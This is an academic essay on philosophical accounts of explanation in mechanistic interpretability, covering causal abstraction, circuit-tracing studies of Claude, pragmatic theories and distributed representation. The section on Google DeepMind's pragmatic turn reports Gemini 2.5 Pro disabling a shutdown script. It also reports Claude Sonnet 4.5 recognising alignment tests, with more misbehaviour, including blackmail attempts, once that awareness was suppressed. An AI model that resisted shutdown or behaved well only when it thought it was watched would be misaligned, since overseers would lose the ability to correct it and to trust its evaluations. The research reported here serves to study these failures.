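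In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should investigate sufficiently complex AI systems as they would investigate living things. Training gives a network's components special roles that programmers do not usually anticipate. Most tools for explaining AI identify which features of an input influenced one output, or which changes to the input would have altered that output. Kästner and Crook think no collection of such results would show how the system works as a whole, and so none would show how it will behave in new situations.

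Their example is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights the influential parts of the picture would point to the label but not explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers found units inside the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explains the mistake and allows them to predict similar ones.

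Chris Olah and colleagues studied an image classifier called InceptionV1. They sorted the units in its first five layers into families by the patterns that activated them most, such as lines or curves. They then traced the connections backwards from the units that seemed to detect curves. The resulting circuit has about 50,000 weights, but a few sentences can describe it. Simple edge filters combine into lines and early curves, which then combine into curves.

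The researchers tested this description in two ways. To check whether the units detected curves in general or only a few particular curved objects, they showed the units artificial curves, and the units responded regardless of fill or colour. One researcher then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the description, and the new network responded very similarly to the original. This is strong evidence for the description, because a wrong one would probably have produced a network that behaved differently.

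Detecting curves is a modest ability compared with a language model's ability to answer questions. Kästner and Crook respond to doubts about network size by arguing that researchers need to find patterns rather than inspect every weight, and that the same pattern may recur many times in a network. They add that researchers have complete access to a network, which no neuroscientist has to a brain. These advantages do not guarantee that a large network contains patterns simple enough for people to understand.

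### What makes an interpretation mechanistic

Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines it as the search for model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of neural networks.

A model-level explanation covers the network but not the sampler or other software around it. It can explain why a token received a probability of 0.047, but not why the sampler picked that token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this is a serious limit for products that use tools or combine several models, because people interact with the whole system.

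An ontic explanation refers to things that exist, whereas other explanations may use convenient fictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for "real, physical entities", which is awkward because they also describe networks as mathematical objects. In their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, they ask more cautiously for real entities within the model. In practice, if an explanation mentions a pattern of activations that stands for curves, the network must contain that pattern.

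A causal-mechanistic explanation must trace every step from cause to effect. This excludes correlations, appeals to purpose, and general laws. A scaling law may explain why Chinchilla has a lower loss than Gopher, but that explanation is not causal-mechanistic.

A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could be wrong. The claim that certain units detect curves is falsifiable because the units might not have responded to the artificial curves.

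Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that an explanation should match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, a property they call explanatory faithfulness. In the example of the two exclusive-or networks, a description based on the units a and b predicts all four outputs of the network with h1 and h2 but gets its intermediate activations wrong.

### Whether a network has causes at all

Páez rejects the whole approach because he thinks that talk of causes in a network is "purely analogical". He discusses Wesley Salmon's account of causation, in which causal processes carry marks or physical quantities, such as energy, through space and time. According to Páez, a network passes on only approximations of real numbers, which are not physical quantities. New mechanists identify entities and activities partly by their place in space and time, so he concludes that a network contains no genuine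 mechanism. He concedes that an approach like Woodward's would suit networks better because it does not depend on physical processes.

Buijsman reaches a similar conclusion by asking what kind of thing software is. Suppose a faulty chip makes the small network print 5 for the input (1, 1). We would say that the machine had malfunctioned, not that the network's answer was 5. The network therefore seems to be an abstract specification that machines can follow correctly or incorrectly. Abstract objects do not cause anything, so strictly speaking a network contains no causes, although a computer running it does.

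Buijsman nevertheless keeps most of Woodward's account. A network's output depends on its inputs and internal values, and he argues that all four conditions on an intervention can hold if we replace causation with this kind of dependence. But equations have no direction, which is the same difficulty that the flagpole raised for Hempel. Some philosophers reply that a given input fixes the output, while a given change in the output could come from many different inputs. Buijsman finds this inadequate because some tools calculate the smallest change of input that would produce a desired output, and that change may be unique. He proposes instead that the direction comes from the order in which any computer must carry out the steps.

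With this proposal, Buijsman concedes much of what a mechanist needs. He suggests that we can rely on the direction of causation in the machines that run the network. If so, an explanation of an output depends on facts about physical systems.

We can also reply to both philosophers that a running model is a physical system. A researcher who overwrites an activation changes what a memory chip stores, not a mathematical function, and a different word appears on the screen. Both changes are physical events, and the intervention meets Woodward's conditions. This reply works best when we want to explain an event of this kind. If we ask why a certain set of weights computes exclusive or on any machine that works properly, the answer is mathematical, as Buijsman says.

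Mechanists might still object that activations are not proper parts. Computers usually simulate a network through operations on large tables of numbers, so no piece of hardware corresponds permanently to one unit. Craver also requires a complete mechanistic explanation to include structural details, which a description of a network leaves out. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* accepts this and calls such descriptions mechanism sketches, which state what the components do and require only that the hardware can reliably distinguish the states involved. Physical details then matter only when they affect the result, for example when a processor is too slow to recognise images in a self-driving car. The order in which the server added numbers in the Feynman experiment was another such detail.

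The objection shows that causal claims are about models as they run, not about lists of weights. It gives no reason to expect any experiment to turn out differently, since Buijsman accepts the same interventions but calls them something else.

### Activation patching

Researchers can often read a property of the input from a network's activations by training a separate classifier, called a probe. Millière and Buckner warn that this does not show that the network uses the information. If you throw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might decode the word they spell from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. Similarly, we could give the small network an extra unit that copies x1 and set the weight from that unit to the output to 0. A probe could read x1 perfectly from the unit, even though the unit never affects the output.

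Activation patching tests whether a network uses an activation by copying it from one run into another. On the small network, the steps are:

1. Choose two inputs that give different outputs. Here the source is (1, 1) and the base is (1, 0).
2. Run the network on the source and record its activations. They are h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, and the output is 0.
3. Run the network on the base. Now h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and the output is 1.
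4. Run it on the base again, but overwrite one activation with its value from the source and let the network compute everything that comes after it.
5. Compare the new output with the two earlier ones, and repeat the procedure for other activations.

Patching h1 gives 2 − 2·0 = 2, and patching h2 gives 1 − 2·1 = −1. Each patch changes the output, so the network uses both units, but neither patch alone produces the source's output of 0. Patching both does, since 2 − 2·1 = 0. A researcher who patched only one unit at a time would learn that both matter but could miss how they work together. Single patches also create combinations of activations that none of the four inputs produces, so the outputs 2 and −1 are evidence about the network's connections, not its ordinary behaviour.

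In a language model, the inputs are two prompts. Researchers may patch a whole layer at one token, a single unit, or a direction in activation space, and they usually measure how far the patch shifts the scores from the base prompt's answer towards the source prompt's answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use patching in their account of when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and the model must use this information in its task. It must also be possible to make the model treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it, by patching in activations from an input that has it. A probe alone can establish only the first condition.

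### Causal abstraction

Patching shows which activations matter, but we may want to make the stronger claim that the network carries out a particular algorithm. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a precise version of this claim, called causal abstraction. It requires interventions on the network to match interventions on the algorithm.

Let N be the network and A an algorithm with its own variables. For each variable V of the algorithm, we choose a set of units H in the network and a function that turns their activations into a value of V. Together these functions form a mapping, τ, from states of the network to states of the algorithm. Let N(b; H ← s) be the state that the network reaches on the base input b when we give the units H the activations they have on the source input s. Let A(b; V ← s) be the state that the algorithm reaches on b when we give V the value it has on s. Then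 A is a causal abstraction of N under τ if, for all inputs b and s and every variable V,

τ(N(b; H ← s)) = A(b; V ← s)

The same must hold when we intervene on several variables at once, even if their values come from different source inputs. In other words, we must get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm. This version covers only interchange interventions, which copy values from other inputs, but the general definition also allows other kinds.

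One algorithm for exclusive or uses two intermediate variables, P and Q. P is true if at least one input is 1, and Q is true if both are. The result Y is 1 if P is true and Q is false, and 0 otherwise. We map h1 to P and h2 to Q, and count each variable as true when its unit is above zero. We count the network's output as 1 if y is above zero, and 0 otherwise.

With (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, interchanging Q in the algorithm leaves P true and makes Q true, so Y changes from 1 to 0. In the network, h1 stays at 1 and h2 becomes 1, so y becomes −1, which the mapping turns into 0, matching the algorithm. On the four inputs, h1 can be 0, 1 or 2 and h2 can be 0 or 1, and the results agree for all six combinations. "At least one but not both" is therefore a causal abstraction of this network.

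It would not be one if y itself had to equal Y, because −1 is not 0. So a claim that a network carries out an algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies a mapping, and the same network may match a different algorithm under a different mapping. Nobody can test every pair of inputs to a language model, so researchers test a sample and report how often the network and the algorithm agree. This makes the claim a matter of degree.

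### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they gave it "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin". It might have first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

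The model's individual units were hard to interpret because most perform several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that approximates these units with 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept. For the Dallas prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer. They drew the result as an attribution graph, removed the features and connections that contributed little, and grouped related features by hand.

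In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features together promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that works alongside the two steps.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers first fixed the groups of features and their labels, then suppressed each group in Claude itself. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features became weaker, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "capital", the features for naming a capital became weaker but "Texas" hardly changed. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.

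In the most telling experiment, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found features for "California" where the Dallas prompt had features for "Texas". They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

Compare this with an algorithm that first computes the state S from the city and then the capital from S. Swapping S between the two prompts changes the algorithm's answer from Austin to Sacramento, and the model's answer changed in the same way. However, the algorithm is not an exact abstraction of the model, because nothing in it corresponds to the shortcut. The researchers also chose how strongly to suppress and activate the features, whereas an ordinary patch copies the recorded values. In the suppression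 tests, they set features to a negative multiple of their original value, which goes further than switching them off. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, and in these the new place was not a US state. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, but weaker evidence about how it normally combines this with the rest of its computation.

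Lindsey and colleagues found the method's results satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are all successes. They describe these cases as existence proofs and as a biased sample that captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. We therefore cannot infer from the Dallas case that the model usually answers such questions in two steps.

Each graph also has gaps. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, so the researchers make up the difference with error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, without explaining them. The Dallas explanation is therefore incomplete by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, which requires a chain without gaps.

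Some of the tests were also easier to pass than they look, because the researchers held activations fixed up to a chosen layer. The effects of an intervention on earlier features were therefore bound to agree with the direct effects in the graph. The researchers give most weight to changes in the model's actual output for this reason. The answer "Sacramento" is stronger evidence because the model could have kept answering "Austin".

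Other researchers have tried the method on a task whose mechanism was already partly known. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by researchers at the AI company Goodfire, reports a test on GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller language model, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Michael Hanna and colleagues had earlier found units in this model that promote years after the one in the prompt and suppress years before it. The Goodfire researchers trained a replacement model with 589,824 features and found several that respond to larger numbers in many contexts.

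But the two descriptions did not fully agree. Goodfire's most influential feature for one of the possible answers favoured large numbers largely regardless of the year in the prompt, so it could promote 62 even when the prompt gave 90. The reason is unclear, though measuring a feature in isolation may hide how it works with others. The test supports the claim that the method finds relevant structure in a different model, but it does not replicate the Dallas circuit. It also suggests that the replacement model may divide up a computation differently from the network.

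### What a mechanism adds to a deduction

Somebody with Claude's weights could deduce "Austin" exactly. They could also deduce "Sacramento", or the result of any other change, by including the change among the conditions. But they would have no reason to try this particular change, because the deduction does not indicate which of the countless possible changes would replace one state with another. Lindsey and colleagues could choose it because they had a hypothesis about which features stood for the state. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accordingly regard support for intervention as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations.

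A mechanism may also explain many cases. The Oakland prompt needs a new deduction, but the graphs for the two prompts have the same arrangement, with "California" in place of "Texas", so one description explains both answers. That description also suggests what to expect for other American cities, although Lindsey and colleagues do not guarantee that the mechanism extends beyond the cases they studied.

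This generality makes the mechanism less accurate. If the model gave the wrong capital for some city, a deduction from the weights would still predict that wrong answer, whereas the two-step mechanism would lead us to expect the right one. We would then have to look for the cause in something the mechanism leaves out, such as the shortcut or the error terms. The deduction may therefore be the only complete explanation available for a single surprising answer.

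A positivist could argue that the mechanism fits the law-based view by treating "activating the 'Texas' features promotes 'Austin'" as a law. This generalization supports predictions about untried prompts, and in principle it follows from the weights and a general premise about machines. But Lindsey and colleagues established it by experiment rather than by deriving it. They also didn't need a law about other models to conclude that the "Texas" features helped cause this model's answer.

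## Pragmatic accounts: explanation relative to a question and a use

Someone who asks why Claude answered "Austin" may want to know why it named the capital of Texas and not of California, or why it named a capital and not another city in Texas. The "Texas" features explain the first, and the features for naming a capital explain the second. Philosophers who defend a pragmatic account think every explanation depends in this way on the question, and also on how someone intends to use the answer.

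AI researchers have recently also used "pragmatic" to describe a view about their own priorities. In pragmatic interpretability, they work on specific safety problems with whatever methods help, and no longer aim to understand a whole network. A researcher can hold this view without accepting a pragmatic account of explanation, and vice versa. For example, she could believe that only a complete causal account would explain a network, and still decide that producing one is a poor use of her time.

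### The parts of a why-question

The best-known pragmatic analysis is in *The Scientific Image* (1980), by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. He divides a why-question into three parts. The topic is the fact to explain, the contrast class contains the topic and its alternatives, and the relevance relation determines what sort of reason counts as an answer. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the topic, X is the contrast class, and A is a statement that stands in the relevance relation to both. The question arises only if P is true and the other members of X are false.

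The Dallas prompt gives two why-questions about a single output:

| | Why "Austin" and not "Sacramento"? | Why "Austin" and not "Houston"? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Claude answered "Austin" | Claude answered "Austin" |
| Contrast class | Capitals of American states | Cities in Texas |
| Relevance relation | Activations that made the difference | Activations that made the difference |
| Answer | "Dallas" activated the "Texas" features | "capital" activated the features for naming a capital |

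The suppression tests on Claude support each answer separately. A derivation from the weights implies "Austin" and so excludes both Sacramento and Houston, but it does not show which numbers determined the state and which determined the kind of place.

The relevance relation can vary too. A user may want to know which word in the prompt mattered, while a data engineer may want to know which training documents taught the model that Dallas is in Texas.

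Van Fraassen's analysis also allows us to explain improbable outputs, which Hempel's statistical model does not. A good answer need not make the topic probable, as long as it favours the topic over the alternatives. Suppose the sampler with scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three tokens picked the second. The scores are a good answer to the question of why it picked the second token and not the third, because they made the second 2.7 times as probable as the third. They are a bad answer to the question of why it picked the second and not the first, because they made the first 20 times as probable as the second, so a good answer to that question would have to cite the seed.

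Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen sets no limits on the relevance relation. An astrologer could choose a relation under which the positions of the planets explain why the model said "Austin". We can exclude this answer by requiring that a change in the cited factor would have led to a different member of the contrast class. The question then determines which causes belong in the answer, but only experiments on the network can show whether a proposed factor is a cause.

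Van Fraassen thought that a change of context could even reverse the flagpole example. In his story, a man builds a tower to a certain height so that its shadow will reach a particular terrace, and the length of the shadow then seems to explain the height of the tower. Similarly, if we ask why a trained network's weight from h2 is −2 and not −1.5, we might answer that, given the other weights, only −2 gives the output 0 for (1, 1). But errors in earlier outputs, not the present output, led the training procedure to change the weight, just as the man's plan, not the shadow, led to the tower's height. So the new question brings in an earlier cause but does not reverse the direction of causation.

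Páez associates pragmatic theories such as van Fraassen's with giving up factivity, the requirement that explanations be true. But an explanation can be relative to a question and still have to be true, because anyone who says "because A" also asserts A.

### Understanding as a skill

Páez gives up factivity. He rejects law-based and mechanistic explanations of networks, and proposes that researchers stop trying to define "explanation" and aim instead for understanding, which people show by using a system successfully.

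He draws on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that understanding is a skill. A student may know that carbon dioxide causes global warming, but she understands why only if she can connect the two through a model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. De Regt adds that standards of intelligibility change. In the seventeenth century, scientists found mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact. After the success of Newton's theory of gravitation, action at a distance became the standard of intelligibility.

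Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski describe the skill more precisely, as the ability to infer correctly what would have happened if things had been different. For example, someone who understands the exclusive-or network can work out that its output for (1, 1) would be 2 if the weight from h2 were 0, while someone who has only memorised the four outputs cannot. We can therefore test understanding by asking people such questions, instead of guessing what is in their heads.

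For large networks, Páez recommends surrogate models, simpler models that approximate the original. A user can follow the branches not taken in a surrogate decision tree to see what would have led to another output. Páez prefers surrogates to methods that only state how one input would have to change, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been higher". Those methods often assume that the inputs do not affect one another, and small changes in an input can lead to very different explanations.

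The user studies that Páez cites only partly support this preference. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), participants who saw only statements of how the input would have to change were no better than those who saw no explanation at identifying the factor behind a system's advice or predicting its advice in new situations. Participants who saw rules became better at identifying the factor but not at predicting, so by Páez's own standard the rules gave them at most part of the understanding they needed. An older study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) found more support for rules in the form of decision trees. Developers seldom run such tests. Of 117 papers that evaluated explanations of the "if your income had been higher" kind, only 36 included a user study.

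People also need different abilities depending on their role. Carlos Zednik (2021), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, sorts these needs by the questions each group is likely to ask. People who operate a system or live with its decisions mostly ask what it does and why, so they need to know how its outputs relate to its inputs and to the world. People who build or repair it also ask how it works and where to change it, so they need to know about its algorithm and parts. With the mammogram classifier, a patient might want to know what in her image led to the result "dense", whereas an engineer might want to know which layer to retrain. A map of the most influential pixels could help the patient without helping the engineer.

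### Useful but false

A surrogate can be useful even if it misdescribes the network. Suppose a bank's network decides on loans by postcode alone. Richer applicants tend to live in the postcodes it favours, so the rule "approve if income is above £30,000" matches the network's decisions for 95 of 100 past applicants. The bank can use the rule to forecast how many loans it will approve next month. But the rule is wrong about why the network refuses applicants. If the network refuses a woman who earns £28,000 and her income then rises to £32,000, it will refuse her again unless she moves to a postcode it favours.

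Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would say that someone who relies on this rule draws the wrong conclusion about what a higher income would change, and so does not understand the network. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that the problem affects every explanation of an opaque model, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original.

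Rudin's argument works against surrogates meant to stand in for a whole model. It does not show that every explanation is false, because a statement can be incomplete and still true. For example, the statement "Claude answers 'Sacramento' when the 'California' features replace the 'Texas' ones" describes very little of the model, but it correctly reports what happened in that experiment.

Páez accepts that surrogates are false but argues that they can be "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Scientists routinely use idealised models, and a surrogate needs to resemble the network only in the functions that interest its user. It should also be "causal enough" for the user to see how the parts depend on one another, and how much causal detail this requires depends on the context.

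On this standard, the income rule is true enough for the bank's forecast but not for advice to the applicant. The standard is therefore sensible, but it keeps more of factivity than Páez suggests, because the surrogate's implications about changes its user may want to make must still be at least approximately true. Páez doubts that this is a reasonable demand, because we cannot verify many statements about what would have happened. This is a serious problem for claims about the climate, which we cannot run again with less carbon dioxide. But anyone with access to the bank's network can test a claim about income by raising the income in the application, leaving the postcode unchanged, and reading the new decision.

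Páez's main example, a list of if-then rules for estimating a patient's risk of stroke, does not support his case. Letham, Rudin and colleagues published the list in 2015, and doctors could use it as easily as existing medical scores. Because the researchers built it from patient data, it is an alternative to an opaque model and does not describe one. It shows that a simple model can predict well, but not that such a model can help anyone understand another model.

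### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had already told the podcaster Robert Wiblin about his doubts, and Wiblin summarized the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on pragmatic interpretability.

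Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists several obstacles to the older aim of reverse-engineering networks. Networks superpose many features, sometimes across layers. When a researcher disables one part, other parts may compensate, which hides what the part normally does. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so one answer may depend on many random draws and several programs. Networks designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to build at the size of leading models. The team still regards reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does not claim it is impossible.

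The team now judges its research by proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective test on a current model. It tracks progress towards a goal for future models, which researchers cannot study yet. In one example, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others who do not know the goal try to discover it. In another, every training example contains a misleading cue, and the researchers must stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data.

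The change followed a disappointing year of work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, for example 3.1 times direction 17 plus 0.8 times direction 402. Training penalises both the difference from the original activations and the number of directions used. Researchers hope each direction will stand for one concept. In early 2024, the team measured its progress by how closely the sums matched the activations, but nobody could say what purpose the match had to serve or how close it had to be.

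The team learned more when it tried to use the directions. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few of them would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Researchers also got poor results when they used the directions to remove knowledge from a model. But the directions helped researchers find things they had not thought to look for, such as representations of whether the model has stored any facts about a person. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that sparse autoencoders do well at finding unexpected concepts but do worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing concepts that researchers already have in mind.

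Sometimes the simplest method does not involve the network's internals. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems after being told that it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and hypothesized that the instruction to finish the problems conflicted with the instruction to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to give the shutdown priority, the model always complied. In van Fraassen's terms, the conflict answers why the model resisted rather than complied, and the new prompt tests that answer. The same change did not always work for some of OpenAI's Codex models, so the answer may not hold for them.

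### A model that recognised its tests

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. According to Google DeepMind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, which give a model opportunities to do wrong. The model was better than its predecessors at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

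According to Nanda, the researchers derived the direction from the difference between a prompt that says the model is in a test and one that says it is talking to a real user. Hua gives another pair in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, with one prompt describing a scenario as fictional and the other as real, and adds that the researchers also used directions from sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind reports that the best method needed only one pair of prompts.

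The result is a good answer for an auditor who asks whether a score of 0% shows that the model is safe. She can conclude that it does not, because a change inside the model was enough to raise the score on the same tests. She does not need to know how the model recognises a test to reach this conclusion.

It is harder to explain why the rate was 0% and not 8%. The obvious explanation is that the model represented the conversation as a test, but the experiment may not isolate that representation, because two prompts can differ in several respects and the direction contains all of those differences. If one of them is related to misbehaviour, subtracting the direction could cause the misbehaviour directly. The experiment would then fail Woodward's condition that an intervention must affect the outcome only through the variable under study. Google DeepMind mentions this possibility but does not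 think it happened here. One way to check would be to subtract the same direction in conversations that the model already represents as real, where misbehaviour should also increase if the direction itself causes it.

The model's remarks about tests are also not a reliable sign of whatever affects its choices. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to attempt blackmail. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* similarly reports that suppressing the relevant features made such remarks much rarer but increased misbehaviour only in some cases. These varied results also make it tempting to choose the direction that produces the most misbehaviour, but the resulting rate would then be meaningless.

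The experiment does not explain why the altered model behaved well in the remaining 92% of cases, or which steps lead from recognising a test to choosing the ethical action. The 8% figure is also not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves with real users, since it describes an altered model in artificial situations.

It is also unclear how much of the model's good record depends on recognising tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that test recognition is not the main reason the model improved on earlier ones, because it also did better in tests that gave it too little context to recognise them. A reader of the LessWrong copy replied that this is weak evidence, because a model with a hidden plan would rarely misbehave anyway. The pattern may not hold for later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often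 than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic also reports that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

Google DeepMind classifies the experiment as work with a model's internals but not as interpretability, because its main purpose was control. Páez counts successful use as a sign of understanding, whereas the team considers this success useful without claiming that anyone understood the model.

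### The case for aiming higher

Some critics fear that proxy tasks will lead researchers away from deep science. A commenter under the post argues that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen how their theories would change the world. The team partly agrees and wants some researchers to keep working this way. But it thinks the field already has too much curiosity-driven work, and that researchers can easily pursue an interesting idea for months without learning anything true. It therefore recommends exploring freely for about two weeks and then looking for a prediction to test. That seems reasonable for choosing between small projects, but a theory like Newton's would probably fail such an early test.

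Another criticism is that proxy tasks would lead researchers, over time, to drop projects that reveal how a model works and keep those that raise a score. Studying a network's internals takes more work than changing a prompt, but a proxy task rewards both only for the result. The post replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as when researchers must discover a hidden goal or predict the effect of an intervention. This answers the criticism for tasks of that kind, but not for the evaluation-awareness experiment, where researchers could succeed without explaining how the model works.

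Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim a few days after the announcement in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares behavioural tests to finding a fault in a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture may be misleading. A debugger, which displays the program's internal state, can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. He thinks seeing a model's internal state matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that the model is honest or that it is hiding its intentions. He also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

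Gao argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can replace a network's activations with the ones their explanation predicts and measure how much worse the network performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these measures, so researchers have to use weaker measures for now. He sees this as room for progress. Google DeepMind would judge the same work by what people can do with it, because it is unclear what a more accurate but still imperfect explanation is worth. They disagree about whether a more accurate explanation has value before anyone finds a use for it.

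Commenters under Gao's post disagree about whether his aim is achievable. One argues that no human being could hold all the detail in a large model, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If Gao settles for answers that are merely more reliable, the commenter sees little reason to call his programme ambitious instead of pragmatic. Another replies that pragmatic methods are limited, because developers who change a model until a warning signal disappears may end up with a model that hides the problem, whereas someone who understood the cause could correct it.

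In an April 2026 reply, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Amer (2026) supports the pragmatic turn but thinks that Google DeepMind says too little about a related problem, proxy tasks that stop tracking their goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would score well on a test but miss strategic deception, and advises researchers to keep looking for such failures in their own tasks. Amer objects that this does not tell them how to recognise a failure before they have spent months on the wrong task, which he regards as the central open problem.

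## Whether a distributed network has separable causal parts

Mechanists explain a network by what its parts do, and ambitious interpretability researchers such as Gao hope to find all those parts. Both assume a network has parts with causal roles of their own. Three philosophers argued in 1990 that some distributed networks have no such parts, or at least none that correspond to the separate things the network has learned.

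### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, describe a network that judged whether sentences such as "Dogs have fur" were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, so its knowledge consisted of 73 numbers, including the biases. They coded each sentence as 16 zeros and ones, eight for the animal followed by eight for the attribute. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for all ten true sentences and below 0.1 for all six false ones. The network then correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

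They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two sets of weights differed in many places, but no particular difference corresponded to the extra sentence.

Ramsey and colleagues contrast this with how we ordinarily think about beliefs. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. The butler says he spent the night at the hotel and came back on that train. Either belief could lead Clouseau to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did. We also assume that a person can forget one thing and nothing else. But in the network, every answer depends on many of the same weights, and each weight helps to store many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition "Dogs have paws" helped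 to cause the answer to "Dogs have fur". They argue that if human memory works this way, which they left open, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

They also concluded that "stores the information that dogs have fur" could not appear in a law-like generalisation, because many different networks can store that information and, in their view, these networks have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe. Ramsey later moved closer to his critics on this point. There is also evidence that large networks with different weights tend to group similar items together, which counts weakly against their view.

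### Distributed storage with distinct effects

In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) dispute one step of Ramsey and colleagues' argument, the inference that if the units and connections that store one item are active, then every item stored in them is active too. Forster and Saidel built a network as a counterexample.

An even simpler network, with two inputs and the output y = w1·x1 + w2·x2, shows how the inference can fail. It has to store both P, that the input (1, 1) gives 1, and Q, that the input (1, −1) gives 3. The weights (0.5, 0.5) would store P alone, and (1.5, −1.5) would store Q alone. Their sum, (2, −1), stores both, and both items contribute to each weight.

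For the input (1, 1), the output is 2 − 1 = 1. P's share of the weights contributes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and Q's share contributes 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so Q has no effect on the answer even though both weights are active. Subtracting Q's share from the weights changes the answer to (1, −1) from 3 to 0 but leaves the answer to (1, 1) at 1.

Ramsey replied that no feature of Forster and Saidel's model is both causally discrete and truly distributed. He could say the same here, since the output also equals 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1.5·(x1 − x2), and when the network is described in terms of the sum and difference of the inputs, each item has its own number. This is correct, but it concedes that a network can be distributed in its weights and still have separate parts under another description, which is what an explanation needs.

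The example is easy, however, because the network is linear and the two input patterns are at right angles. For the input (1, 0), P and Q both contribute to the output. In Ramsey and colleagues' network, the codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share six of their eight ones, and the hidden units are nonlinear, so the network may not divide as neatly. They conceded that they could not rule out a hidden system of discrete parts and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought their critics had to show that such a system was likely.

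Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replies that beliefs do not need discrete inner parts. A representation spread over many weights can have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument that only a discrete part can. She adds that psychologists could still cite beliefs as causes even if the theory of networks did not refer to the structures that realise them. Similarly, she says, geneticists cite a gene as the cause of sickle cell anaemia, although its chemical structure probably has no special significance for biochemistry.

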